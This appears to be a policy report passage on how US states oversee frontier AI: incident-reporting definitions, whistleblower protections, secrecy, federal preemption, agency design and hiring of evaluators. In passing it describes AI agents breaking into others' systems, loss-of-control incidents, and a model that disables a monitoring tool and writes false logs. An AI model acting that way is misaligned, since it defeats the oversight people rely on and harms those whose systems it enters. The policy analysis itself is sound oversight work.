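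GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide what to report, when and how.

A wider definition would not fully solve this, because a company can only report what it finds. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or learns the relevant facts, so a company that searches carelessly could overlook a serious incident and still meet them. The frameworks must describe how a company identifies incidents, but none of the three laws sets a minimum standard for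 searching the company's logs.

Matias and Zhang are also concerned about models that the laws do not cover. The reporting duty applies only to frontier models, although California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving other models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

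### Rewriting the definition

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on September 18, 2026, asked the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) for recommendations by November 16 on extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The Governor's announcement of the results, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for expanded incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and emergency shutdown powers.

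These are recommendations, and only new legislation can change the duty to report. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

A federal bill that has since been revised by its sponsor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), offers one possible wording. Its July 2026 text counts any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm.

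Under that text, the Hugging Face breach would probably be reportable, but the Anthropic intrusions would raise a dispute over what "loss of control" means. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the failures at frontier labs came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting their developers, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. A company that took this view could conclude that it had lost control of a network setting rather than a model. Thallam still suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime. That suggestion is sound, because a poorly isolated test can harm outsiders whatever caused the failure.

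It might be easier to define an incident by an observable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. This would cover the Hugging Face and Anthropic intrusions without requiring anyone to decide what the model intended. It might not cover the visa applications, since that website is meant for public use.

The history of cybersecurity reporting suggests that even a simpler definition could take years to settle. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

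A broad definition also creates work for the officials who receive the reports. An automated scan like Anthropic's in August can flag millions of transcripts, nearly all of which would be useless to a state. Officials could miss serious cases if companies sent them every minor boundary violation, but they would again depend on the companies' judgement if companies filtered the reports first. A state could manage this with short notices for minor events and fuller reports for serious ones, but someone would still have to check that companies were classifying events correctly.

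### Employees as a source of evidence

A whistleblower can tell officials about a test that management left out of a summary, or about staff who disagreed with its conclusion. In all three states, members of the public can also report a critical safety incident. However, officials do not have to review those reports, and few outsiders can see what happens inside a developer.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they disclose information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by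 clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who raised a concern monthly, and report to the company's directors quarterly.

The protection does not extend to engineers outside the safety team, who have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even a covered employee might not be protected when telling the state about another breach like the one at Hugging Face. If the breach is not a critical safety incident, the company does not violate the reporting rule by staying silent about it. The employee would then need to show a catastrophic danger or find another violation, such as a false public statement or a broken promise in the company's framework. If the legislature widened the definition of a critical safety incident, it would also make it safer for employees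 to speak up.

The labour-law part of SB 53 defines an incident slightly more widely. Its definition covers foundation models in general, and includes unauthorised access to weights that causes only property damage. But this definition only helps determine which employees are covered, and companies do not have to report the additional incidents.

California protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with suitable authority inside the company. Cal OES, which reads incident reports, is not on that list, so it may not learn of an employee's warning unless the attorney general forwards it. Illinois's list includes its emergency management agency. New York's final act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on other laws.

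### Secrets, and who may see them

A developer can redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. The California and New York laws do not expressly allow officials to inspect that original. If the attorney general sued, the state could seek it through discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. But the attorney general would first need grounds to sue, and the evidence for them might be in the redacted passage.

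From 2028, private auditors in Illinois will be able to read a developer's unredacted documents, although the developer can forbid them to take notes or make copies. The state will receive the auditor's report with redactions, so the auditor may know more about the developer's compliance than the officials who enforce the law.

Some secrecy is sensible, because an incident report could explain how to bypass a safeguard, and companies might write less if competitors could read their reports. But confidentiality also limits which experts a state can consult. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict reports on internal use to personnel with a specific need to know. The law also lists who can receive incident reports from officials, and the list does not include private evaluators or other states.

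New York's office may, at its discretion, send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to "other governmental entities". This wording seems broad enough to include California's officials, but California's law does not expressly allow them to send the same kinds of material to New York. If the states want to investigate an incident together, their lawyers should settle whether California can share this material before an incident occurs.

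### Is transparency enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has criticised SB 53 for having no systematic verification. Under the law, Cal OES has to review incident reports, but no agency has to check whether a framework is adequate, whether a company follows it, or whether the published test results are correct. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025) that calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach".

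*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reasonably argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If California had required a particular hacking test in 2025, companies might still be running it long after every new model could pass. Companies can revise their frameworks within weeks, and the law lets the attorney general enforce them.

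Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend "trust but verify" partly by arguing that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. They want stronger evaluation, and they want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They therefore disagree with the critics mostly about how soon verification has to follow disclosure.

The events of 2026 support the critics on incident reporting. The agent break-ins were the kind of evidence that SB 53's supporters hoped to collect, yet the law did not require companies to report them. The case for flexible frameworks is stronger, because California could let companies choose their tests while also defining incidents more broadly and giving officials access to test records and results.

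Legal access would not be enough without staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposed federal framework that would require a government evaluation before each release. The evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind companies only when the evaluator had the staff and tools to finish on time. A California power to test models could fail in the same way. But if the state hired testers without changing the law, they would still need a developer's permission to examine anything beyond the public version of its model.

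### How federal law could displace state law

SB 53 bans local rules about catastrophic risk, but it seems to leave a city free to decide which test results to ask for before buying an AI system. This access is modest, but it does not depend on a state agency.

The larger threat to state evaluation comes from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example by placing too great a burden on trade between states. SB 53 still took effect in 2026, and New York and Illinois still finished their own laws.

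The administration has also created few binding duties that a state law could conflict with. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes a June order for a voluntary framework under which developers would engage with the government before releasing a model. A company can take part in the framework and still send its reports to Cal OES. A federal statute could displace the state laws much more directly, but none of the three main bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state rules.

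SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a federal agency bought a model under a contract that required secrecy, the developer might argue that it could not tell California about an incident involving that model. A court would have to decide whether the conflict was strict enough for the exemption to apply.

The other concession lets federal incident reporting replace state reporting. Hoefer recounts that after the visa applications came to light, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a federal reporting process. If that process is at least roughly as strict as SB 53, Cal OES may accept it as a substitute, even if it does not require companies to report to California. New York has a similar clause but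 requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time. California does not, so a San Francisco company's incident could be reported to the federal government and New York but not to Cal OES.

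## Where the expertise sits in a state government

An incident report is useful only if the official who reads it understands what it describes. States have three main ways to provide that expertise. They can create a specialist body, as California's SB 1047 would have done in 2024, add a unit to an existing regulator, as New York has done, or divide the work among general agencies, as California does under SB 53. Illinois has chosen a design close to SB 53's, with reports going to its emergency management agency and attorney general.

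Where a state places its AI specialists affects how many of them work together, who can overrule them, how soon they can start and how easily a legislature can cut them. No state has yet run a specialist body for frontier AI, and New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027. So the evidence comes mostly from bill texts, appointments and the arguments people made at the time.

### The specialist body California almost created

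SB 1047 changed its mind about the state's experts twice in six months. Senator Scott Wiener's version of March 20, 2024 put a Frontier Model Division inside the California Department of Technology. That department plans and oversees the state government's own computer systems, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so it had little experience of supervising private companies. The Division would have had to:

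- review the safety certifications that developers submitted each year
- advise the attorney general on possible violations
- write guidance and standards for preventing unreasonable risks
- accredit outside parties to certify developers
- publish anonymised reports of safety incidents
- run confidential meetings where developers could share safety methods without breaking antitrust law
- draft jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom a model had injured
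- advise the Legislature on AI bills

Developers could not have ignored the Division's guidance. Before training a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities. It would have had to incorporate all applicable guidance, including the Division's, in that decision and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

In June, legislators moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) and placed it under a new Board of Frontier Models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists five board members. Subject to Senate confirmation, the governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one member of any background.

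The July 3 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives the fullest description of the Division. The Division kept most of its earlier tasks, though it would only advise on how to conduct audits instead of accrediting the auditors. It also gained some difficult new tasks. From 2027, it would update the computing threshold every year by regulation. It would also describe which kinds of AI event might amount to a state of emergency, and appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim one. Developers would have to "consider" its guidance, a weaker duty than incorporating it.

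Developers would also have sent the Division their safety protocols, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. But testing models was not among the Division's twelve listed duties, and the bill gave it no express right to use them. Of the five levels of capacity, its mandate covered reading and some questioning. A Division that hired good engineers could have judged whether a test was well designed, but it would have had to rely on the developer's report of the result.

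In August, Wiener removed the Division from the bill altogether. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, attributes the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* to stakeholders' worries about "excessive institutional overhead". GovOps took over the Division's three most important tasks: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. Compliance statements and incident reports went to the attorney general. The amendments dropped the emergency guidance, the advisory committees and the duty to advise the attorney general.

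The board survived and grew to nine members. In the final text from the California Legislature, the governor appoints five, who must come from these fields:

- open-source AI
- the AI industry
- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- AI safety
- the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

The Speaker appoints two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints two members of its choice. GovOps's regulations and guidance could not take effect until the board approved them.

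### The case against the Division

Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* (2024) reports that many worried the Division would lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology. The worry was reasonable, but removing the Division did not resolve it, because GovOps inherited the most technical tasks, including the computing threshold and the safety guidance, without the office that might have hired people to do them.

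Anthropic made a better argument in a July 2024 letter. It wrote that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, yet the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. If a developer could not write clear rules for itself, a state agency might well write bad ones for everybody. Anthropic warned that the state could "simply be wrong about what is actually effective" and impose burdens that did not make anyone safer.

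This is a strong argument against binding guidance but a much weaker one against employing experts. An office can read test reports, ask questions and publish what it learns without telling companies which tests to run. It might also find the ambiguities that Anthropic described, across several companies instead of one. Wiener could have kept the Division and removed its power to issue guidance.

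The August amendments did nearly the opposite. They removed the office but kept the guidance, and they made the rules for auditors binding, whereas the Division's advice would have been optional. In the letter that followed, Anthropic (2024) welcomed the Division's removal and the narrower scope for penalties before harm occurs, but still objected to parts of the auditing rules and to the role of GovOps.

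Supporters of state oversight had a different concern, that companies cannot be the only judges of their own safety. The Assembly committee's analysis opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. That concern supports some kind of outside scrutiny, but it does not establish that a new agency has to provide it.

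### What the board would have offered

On paper, the nine-member board had the broadest expertise of any state body discussed here. A weapons specialist, a cybersecurity specialist and an AI safety researcher could have caught mistakes that a general administrator would miss. For example, they might have noticed that a proposed biology threshold measured textbook knowledge when the danger came from laboratory skill.

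A board that approves rules is a poor substitute for a staff. The bill did not specify how many employees the board should have or how often its members should meet. Developers would have reported serious incidents to the attorney general, and nothing in the board's mandate required its experts to see those reports.

The board was also better protected from AI companies than from the politicians those companies might lobby. Members could not hold a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, do incompatible work or take instructions from anyone. But whoever appointed a member could dismiss that member at will. The governor appointed five of the nine, so a governor who disliked a draft rule could have dismissed a majority of the board, although the Senate would have had to confirm new appointees. The governor could also dismiss the board's executive officer.

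The nine-member board would also have been slow to get started. It was due to begin on January 1, 2026, fifteen months after the bill reached Newsom's desk, and GovOps had another year to issue its first rules. Five members and the executive officer would have needed Senate confirmation. A new body has to find offices, write job descriptions and set up secure systems before anyone can read a confidential document.

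Once such a body exists, a statute gives it some protection, because abolishing it requires another statute. Withholding its funding is easier. The July text let the Division collect fees but made the Legislature approve any spending. The bill's section on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, would not have taken effect without money in the budget. A specialist body is also an obvious target for cuts because legislators can remove it as a separate item without touching schools or fire services, and the Division was cut this way before it had hired anybody.

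### What the veto objected to

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions the board only once, in a neutral summary of the bill. His objections concerned which models the state should regulate and how.

Newsom first objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The bill's structure supports this objection, because GovOps could have changed the computing threshold every year but not the additional requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. Officials would have needed new legislation to cover a dangerous model that cost less.

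Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This objection is less persuasive for catastrophic risks. A model that helps somebody design a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails, and the developer may not know who is using it for what.

His broadest demand was that regulation rest on evidence and keep pace with the technology. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in AI's national security implications.

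In giving these reasons, Newsom said little directly about state capacity, but they imply that California needed more of it. The state can check a cost threshold using a company's accounts and training records. Newsom wanted to consider whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", and that requires people who can test models. Extending the law to smaller models would give those people many more models to test. An official who took the veto message literally would have asked the Legislature for a larger technical staff than SB 1047 provided.

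Newsom did not ask for one. He pointed to guidance the federal AI safety institute was developing and to risk analyses of critical infrastructure that state agencies were carrying out under his 2023 executive order. After the veto, he convened the expert group that produced the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues. These outside experts were well suited to writing a report, but they were not state employees who could read a developer's filings the following year.

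SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, did not resolve his main objection either. It still uses computing power and company revenue, not tests of a model's risk, to decide which developers it covers. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The enacted law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes, which the Legislature can ignore.

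### New York's office inside a financial regulator

New York took the second route. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the RAISE Act, as first drafted, imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's and gave the Department of Financial Services (DFS) broad authority to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. DFS staff may now have to supply some of the missing detail.

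The act creates an office within DFS that reports to the superintendent of financial services, according to the definition reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office registers large frontier developers, receives incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, writes rules, reports each year on frontier model safety and recommends changes to the law.

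State officials do not appear to have explained publicly why they chose DFS. They may have chosen it mainly because it supervises banks and insurers. It already handles confidential filings from large companies, and its cybersecurity rules for financial firms require them to report incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the RAISE Act. It also has lawyers who write technical rules and investigators who are used to questioning reluctant companies.

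Using an existing financial regulator could also help states cooperate. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential AI safety reports to other states. A new agency would have to build such a channel or negotiate access to an existing one.

DFS staff don't learn from any of this experience how to draw out a model's full ability in a test. Two competent bank examiners should find roughly the same balance in a set of accounts, but two competent teams testing the same AI model may get different results because one used better tools or a larger budget. DIGIT will need to hire for this skill, because the rest of the department has little reason to employ people who have it.

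DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, came from a different field, law and compliance. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced that he would oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act as deputy director. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes him as a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and taught compliance at Fordham Law. As of early December, Gilman was the only DIGIT employee whose appointment had attracted public notice.

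A compliance lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that must start by designing forms and writing rules. Gilman should be able to recognise a framework that sounds strict but commits the company to very little. At the September announcement, Hochul said the state could also investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A lawyer can check whether a developer has a written shutdown procedure and has assigned someone to carry it out, but finding out whether the procedure would stop every running copy of a model requires an engineer who understands the developer's systems, and probably a live drill.

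The existing department let DIGIT start fairly quickly once it had somebody in charge. Its registration portal opened on November 10, seven weeks after the announcement. But almost six months passed between the final signing of the law and that first hire, which left Gilman about fifteen weeks before the law took effect. Placing an office inside an established regulator saves time on payroll, buildings and legal procedure, but it did not save New York much time in finding the first person to hire.

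DIGIT's independence depends heavily on DFS. DIGIT reports to the DFS superintendent, whom the governor appoints subject to Senate confirmation, so a governor who wanted to avoid a fight with a developer could put pressure on DIGIT through the superintendent. The superintendent is also responsible for banks and insurers. If a large insurer were close to collapse, DFS might reasonably move its best technical staff to that problem for a few months.

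The same arrangement gives DIGIT some protection from budget cuts. A legislature is unlikely to abolish a department that supervises Wall Street, and large frontier developers must pay assessments that fund the state's AI oversight. The greater danger is that DIGIT survives but never grows beyond a few lawyers. To prevent this, legislators could require DFS to publish the number of technical staff in the office, since an annual report on model safety might not reveal that nobody there had tested a model.

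### A second team in the attorney general's office

Attorney General Letitia James announced another AI team on November 17, 2026, about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) will lead enforcement of the act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit and that hiring is under way.

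DIGIT collects most of the information, and ASSET takes the serious cases to court. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to file a required report or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. DIGIT itself can impose civil penalties only for certain violations involving disclosures and the assessments that developers pay.

One clear advantage of this division is that New Yorkers elect their attorney general, so the governor cannot dismiss a prosecutor who sues a politically important company. ASSET may also receive information that DIGIT does not, through a portal that James's office publicised in September, where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. If an employee's account contradicted a developer's filing, ASSET would have a reason to look at the filing again.

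But most cases would need both teams. Suppose a developer files a summary with DIGIT concluding that a model it uses internally poses no material risk of escaping the developer's control. An employee then tells the attorney general that the tests behind the summary were badly designed. ASSET has the witness and the power to sue, while DIGIT has the summary and, ideally, a sense of how it compares with other developers' filings. Neither team has yet announced a specialist who could judge whether the tests were badly designed.

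ASSET will also have a lot of other work. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that it will cover privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety. It will help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that could harm children and on AI-generated intimate images. It is also supposed to provide technical expertise for investigations elsewhere in the office. This work can regularly involve identifiable victims, whereas the RAISE Act may produce a handful of ambiguous reports a year. A unit leader with two engineers would find it hard to justify reserving one for frontier models.

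ASSET may also be easier to dissolve than DIGIT. The RAISE Act requires an office within DFS, but James set up ASSET as part of her own office, and a later attorney general with different priorities could presumably reorganise it. If ASSET's engineers are the only ones in the state who understand frontier models, the state could lose that expertise without a vote in the legislature.

### California's four agencies

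California has no equivalent of DIGIT. Its frontier AI work falls to four existing bodies:

- **Cal OES** receives incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use.
- **GovOps** sets the terms for private assessors under SB 813, runs the auditor registry under AB 1405 and drafts recommendations under Newsom's September 2026 executive order.
- **The Department of Technology**, which is part of GovOps, recommends updates to the legal definitions.
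- **The attorney general** sues developers and is one of the officials to whom protected employees can report concerns.

Almost all of these tasks have a counterpart in SB 1047, which makes it possible to follow what happened to the Division's duties.

| Task | Division in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | California in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | Division | Attorney general | Cal OES |
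| Review developers' safety documents | Division | Attorney general receives them | No agency has to |
| Update the computing threshold | Division, by regulation | GovOps, with the board's approval | Department of Technology recommends; Legislature decides |
| Write safety guidance | Division | GovOps, with the board's approval | No agency under SB 53 |
| Set terms for private evaluators | Division, by guidance | GovOps, by binding regulation | GovOps, under SB 813 |
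| Advise the attorney general on violations | Division | No named body | No named body |
| Sue developers | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

It is no longer clear who is responsible for three of these tasks: reviewing safety documents, writing safety guidance and advising the attorney general. All three require judgement about the technology, unlike receiving reports, which someone can do without understanding them.

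As drafted in July 2025, SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that sent them to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, instead. Companies may write more frankly to an agency that cannot sue them, but the change also means the attorney general's lawyers do not automatically see the state's best evidence.

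As an emergency agency, Cal OES works around the clock and knows how to coordinate police, hospitals and utilities. If a model were helping somebody attack a water system, that coordination would matter more in the first hour than an explanation of how the model worked. Cal OES also houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose analysts could probably understand a report of a computer intrusion.

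They might find a report of deception much harder. In the earlier example of a model that switches off a monitoring tool and writes false log entries, an analyst has to work out whether the model was hiding its behaviour or made a programming error that looked like concealment. The answer depends on the model's instructions, its written reasoning and how it behaved in similar runs. Cal OES does not appear to have said publicly who reads frontier AI reports or what background they have, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone there could ask for the right evidence.

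The reader could not easily turn to another agency for an answer either. The Department of Technology employs computing specialists, but its task under SB 53 is to review definitions. GovOps will eventually know which private assessors are competent, but it has until 2028 to set the terms for designating them. The attorney general may need a technical opinion before deciding whether there is a case. Cal OES can forward an incident report to any of these agencies, but no law makes any of them responsible for working out what happened.

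On the earlier estimate, a team of five could review every model release in a year and commission four outside evaluations. If California divided those five among four agencies, three agencies would have one specialist each. Those specialists would have no colleague to check their reasoning or cover for them when they were ill, and if one resigned, their agency would have no expertise left.

Spreading the work let California start quickly. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, because Cal OES and the attorney general's office already existed. That was enough time to set up a way to receive reports, but it is less clear that it was enough to prepare anyone to judge them. The agent break-ins of the following summer showed how difficult those judgements can be.

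General agencies are also hard to cut, since legislators are unlikely to propose abolishing a state's emergency services to save money on AI oversight. But the AI work inside them is easy to neglect. If Cal OES needs people for a wildfire, it can reassign the employee who reads AI reports without asking anyone outside the agency. The Legislature would not see a cut in the budget, because the AI work had no separate budget.

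This seems to be common across the country. Fox-Sowell cites a November 2026 survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, in which at least 46 states had named someone to direct their AI initiatives. Yet 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The officials directing these initiatives mostly manage the government's own use of AI, which is easier than checking a frontier developer's claims. A state that also asks them to check those claims should not assume they have the staff to do it.

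### One technical unit or several

A state that can afford only a few specialists would probably do best with a single technical unit that works for several agencies. California could place the unit in GovOps and require it to advise Cal OES on reports and the attorney general on cases. This would restore the most useful part of the 2024 Division without its power to issue guidance, which Anthropic criticized most. Cal OES could already share incident reports with such a unit, but the Legislature would need to make clear that the unit's staff also need to see the summaries of risk from internal use.

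New York could do the same by letting ASSET call on DIGIT's engineers, once DIGIT has hired some. But a single unit can make mistakes or come under pressure, and nobody else in the government would be able to tell. If DIGIT decided that a report was harmless, an attorney general without technical staff would have little basis for disagreeing. Two separate teams could check each other's work if each had ten people, but with only two people each, they would spend much of their time learning the same things. New York therefore has more to gain at first from sharing its specialists, provided that the attorney general can also hire an outside expert when the two offices disagree.

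California may soon have to choose who decides that a model is dangerous enough to shut down, if the legislation Governor-elect Becerra has promised includes the emergency shutdown powers recommended in November. The July 2024 version of SB 1047 had the Division prepare for that decision, through guidance on what would count as an AI emergency and a committee to advise the governor. None of the four agencies that now share the Division's work has been assigned that task.

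## Hiring technical staff under state employment rules

If California put a technical unit in GovOps, civil-service rules would keep its manager from simply advertising for a model evaluator, agreeing a salary and hiring the best applicant. States adopted these rules largely to stop politicians from rewarding supporters with jobs. Under them, officials decide in advance what each job involves, what it pays and how people qualify for it, which is difficult for a job that hardly existed five years ago.

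### One vacancy in California

The manager first needs an authorised position, a post that the state budget provides for. If GovOps has no suitable position, it will normally have to request one in the next annual budget.

The job then has to fit a classification, a standard category of work with its own minimum qualifications and pay range. The closest match is probably Information Technology Specialist III, the "expert advisor" level in the California Department of Technology's *State IT Class Series Career Paths & Salary Ranges* (2023). Creating a new classification would need the State Personnel Board's approval and could take a long time. CalHR (2025), the state's human resources department, reports that in August 2025 the board approved a "long-awaited" merger of 67 general classifications into eight. The merger took effect the following January.

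An outsider must pass an exam before applying for a California state job. Each job classification has its own exam, according to Cal Expo's *State Hiring Process*, a guide for applicants to one state agency. Those who pass go on an eligible list, and the Office of the State Public Defender's *Careers & Fellowship* page says departments can typically appoint only people in the list's top three ranks. The person appointed must also meet the classification's minimum qualifications, under a State Personnel Board rule described in the California Department of General Services' *Hiring Guides*. An AI researcher who has never considered working for the state is unlikely to be on any of these lists.

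After that, the process is more flexible than its reputation suggests. CalHR's *Accelerating Government Hiring*, the state's new guide for managers, lets them sort applications into yes, maybe and no instead of scoring them. They can also replace the interview with a practical test. For example, GovOps could give candidates a flawed model evaluation and ask them to find the mistakes. The interview panel needs the hiring manager and one other person of at least the same rank as the post. Neither has to know anything about AI, so for the first hire GovOps should borrow an outside expert to help judge the answers.

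State employers then check references and, for some jobs, criminal records. One California state job advertisement for a board that licenses the beauty industry requires fingerprint clearance before hiring because the employee would see criminal records. An evaluator handling an unreleased model would probably need stricter vetting.

| Stage | Published time |
|---|---|
| Create the post | Up to a year, if it has to wait for the next budget |
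| Create a classification, if needed | Nearly five months from approval to effect in the 2025 merger |
| Exam | The candidate takes it before applying |
| Screen applications | 23.6 staff hours on average, falling to about 4 under the new guide |
| Interviews, references and checks | No separate figure |
| Whole recruitment | About 90 days for most jobs |
| Probation | 6 or 12 months |

The screening figures come from the California Governor's Office's *California accelerates and modernizes state hiring process* (2026), and the length of probation comes from the California Department of Technology's *State hiring process*. Abridged's *California recruits thousands of state workers a year* (2026) is the source for the 90-day figure, which is how long CalHR's director, Monica Erickson, said most recruitments "should take". Some take longer, often because managers choose their criteria or assemble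 a panel only after applications arrive. One person applied for a tax technician job in May, had an interview in early June, gave her references in early July and was still waiting in August.

The new guide saves up to 20 hours of staff time per recruitment, or two and a half working days. That helps a busy personnel office, but it will not by itself shorten a three-month hiring process much. Hiring would still take longer than Anthropic took to replace Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2.

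California could save more time by running one search for all four of its agencies with frontier AI duties. CalHR is already extending this approach, which it calls pooled hiring, and plans a handbook for departments (*New Pooled Hiring Model Accelerates State Recruitment and Boosts Student Pipeline*, 2026).

New York's experience suggests that exams are only part of the delay. The state advertised DIGIT's top job for the RAISE Act in February 2026, in the New York State Department of Financial Services' job posting *Deputy Director, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)*. The job had the same civil-service title, Special Assistant, as two more junior DIGIT posts that require no exam, so it probably required none either. Hochul announced the appointment on September 21, about seven months after the job was advertised.

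### What evaluators earn

California pays an IT Specialist III $114,084 to $152,880 a year, according to OTSI's *Strategic Technologies Leader*, a state job advertisement from May 2026. The range has risen by only 6% since July 2023, and people new to state employment start at the bottom of it. Candidates from other states can interview but have to live in California to take the job.

The closest match among New York's published vacancies is the Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Policy* (2026), a post in DIGIT. It pays up to $160,911, or $4,000 more around New York City. The person hired would manage "AI experts", so those experts may earn less.

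Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers between £65,000 and £145,000 to people who test whether a model's safeguards can withstand attack, according to its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement. The American federal centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offered up to $197,200 in NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026). The nonprofit METR pays far more, according to *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, its advertisement for someone to run its evaluations.

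| Employer and post | Posted | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| California, IT Specialist III | May 2026 | $114,084–$152,880 |
| New York, DIGIT assistant director | August 2026 | $127,507–$160,911 |
| AISI, misuse red team | September 2026 | About $87,000–$195,000 |
| Federal centre, agent security | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 |
| METR, evaluation execution | August 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |

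METR's lowest salary is two and a half times what California would pay a newcomer and 78% more than the top of DIGIT's range. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", so these figures are a rough guide to base pay at those labs too. Labs can also offer shares, which a nonprofit cannot.

### Empty posts and the wrong kind of AI skill

California's agencies already have many unfilled posts. Average vacancy rates for the year to June 2025 were 32.7% at GovOps, 23.1% at Cal OES, 17.3% at the attorney general's Department of Justice and 14.5% at the Department of Technology, according to the California Department of Finance's *Position Vacancy Report* (2026). GovOps is so small that its rate could reflect a dozen or so jobs, and agencies sometimes leave posts open to save money. Still, GovOps has the most to do under SB 813 and AB 1405, and it had either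 the most trouble keeping its posts filled or the least urgency about filling them.

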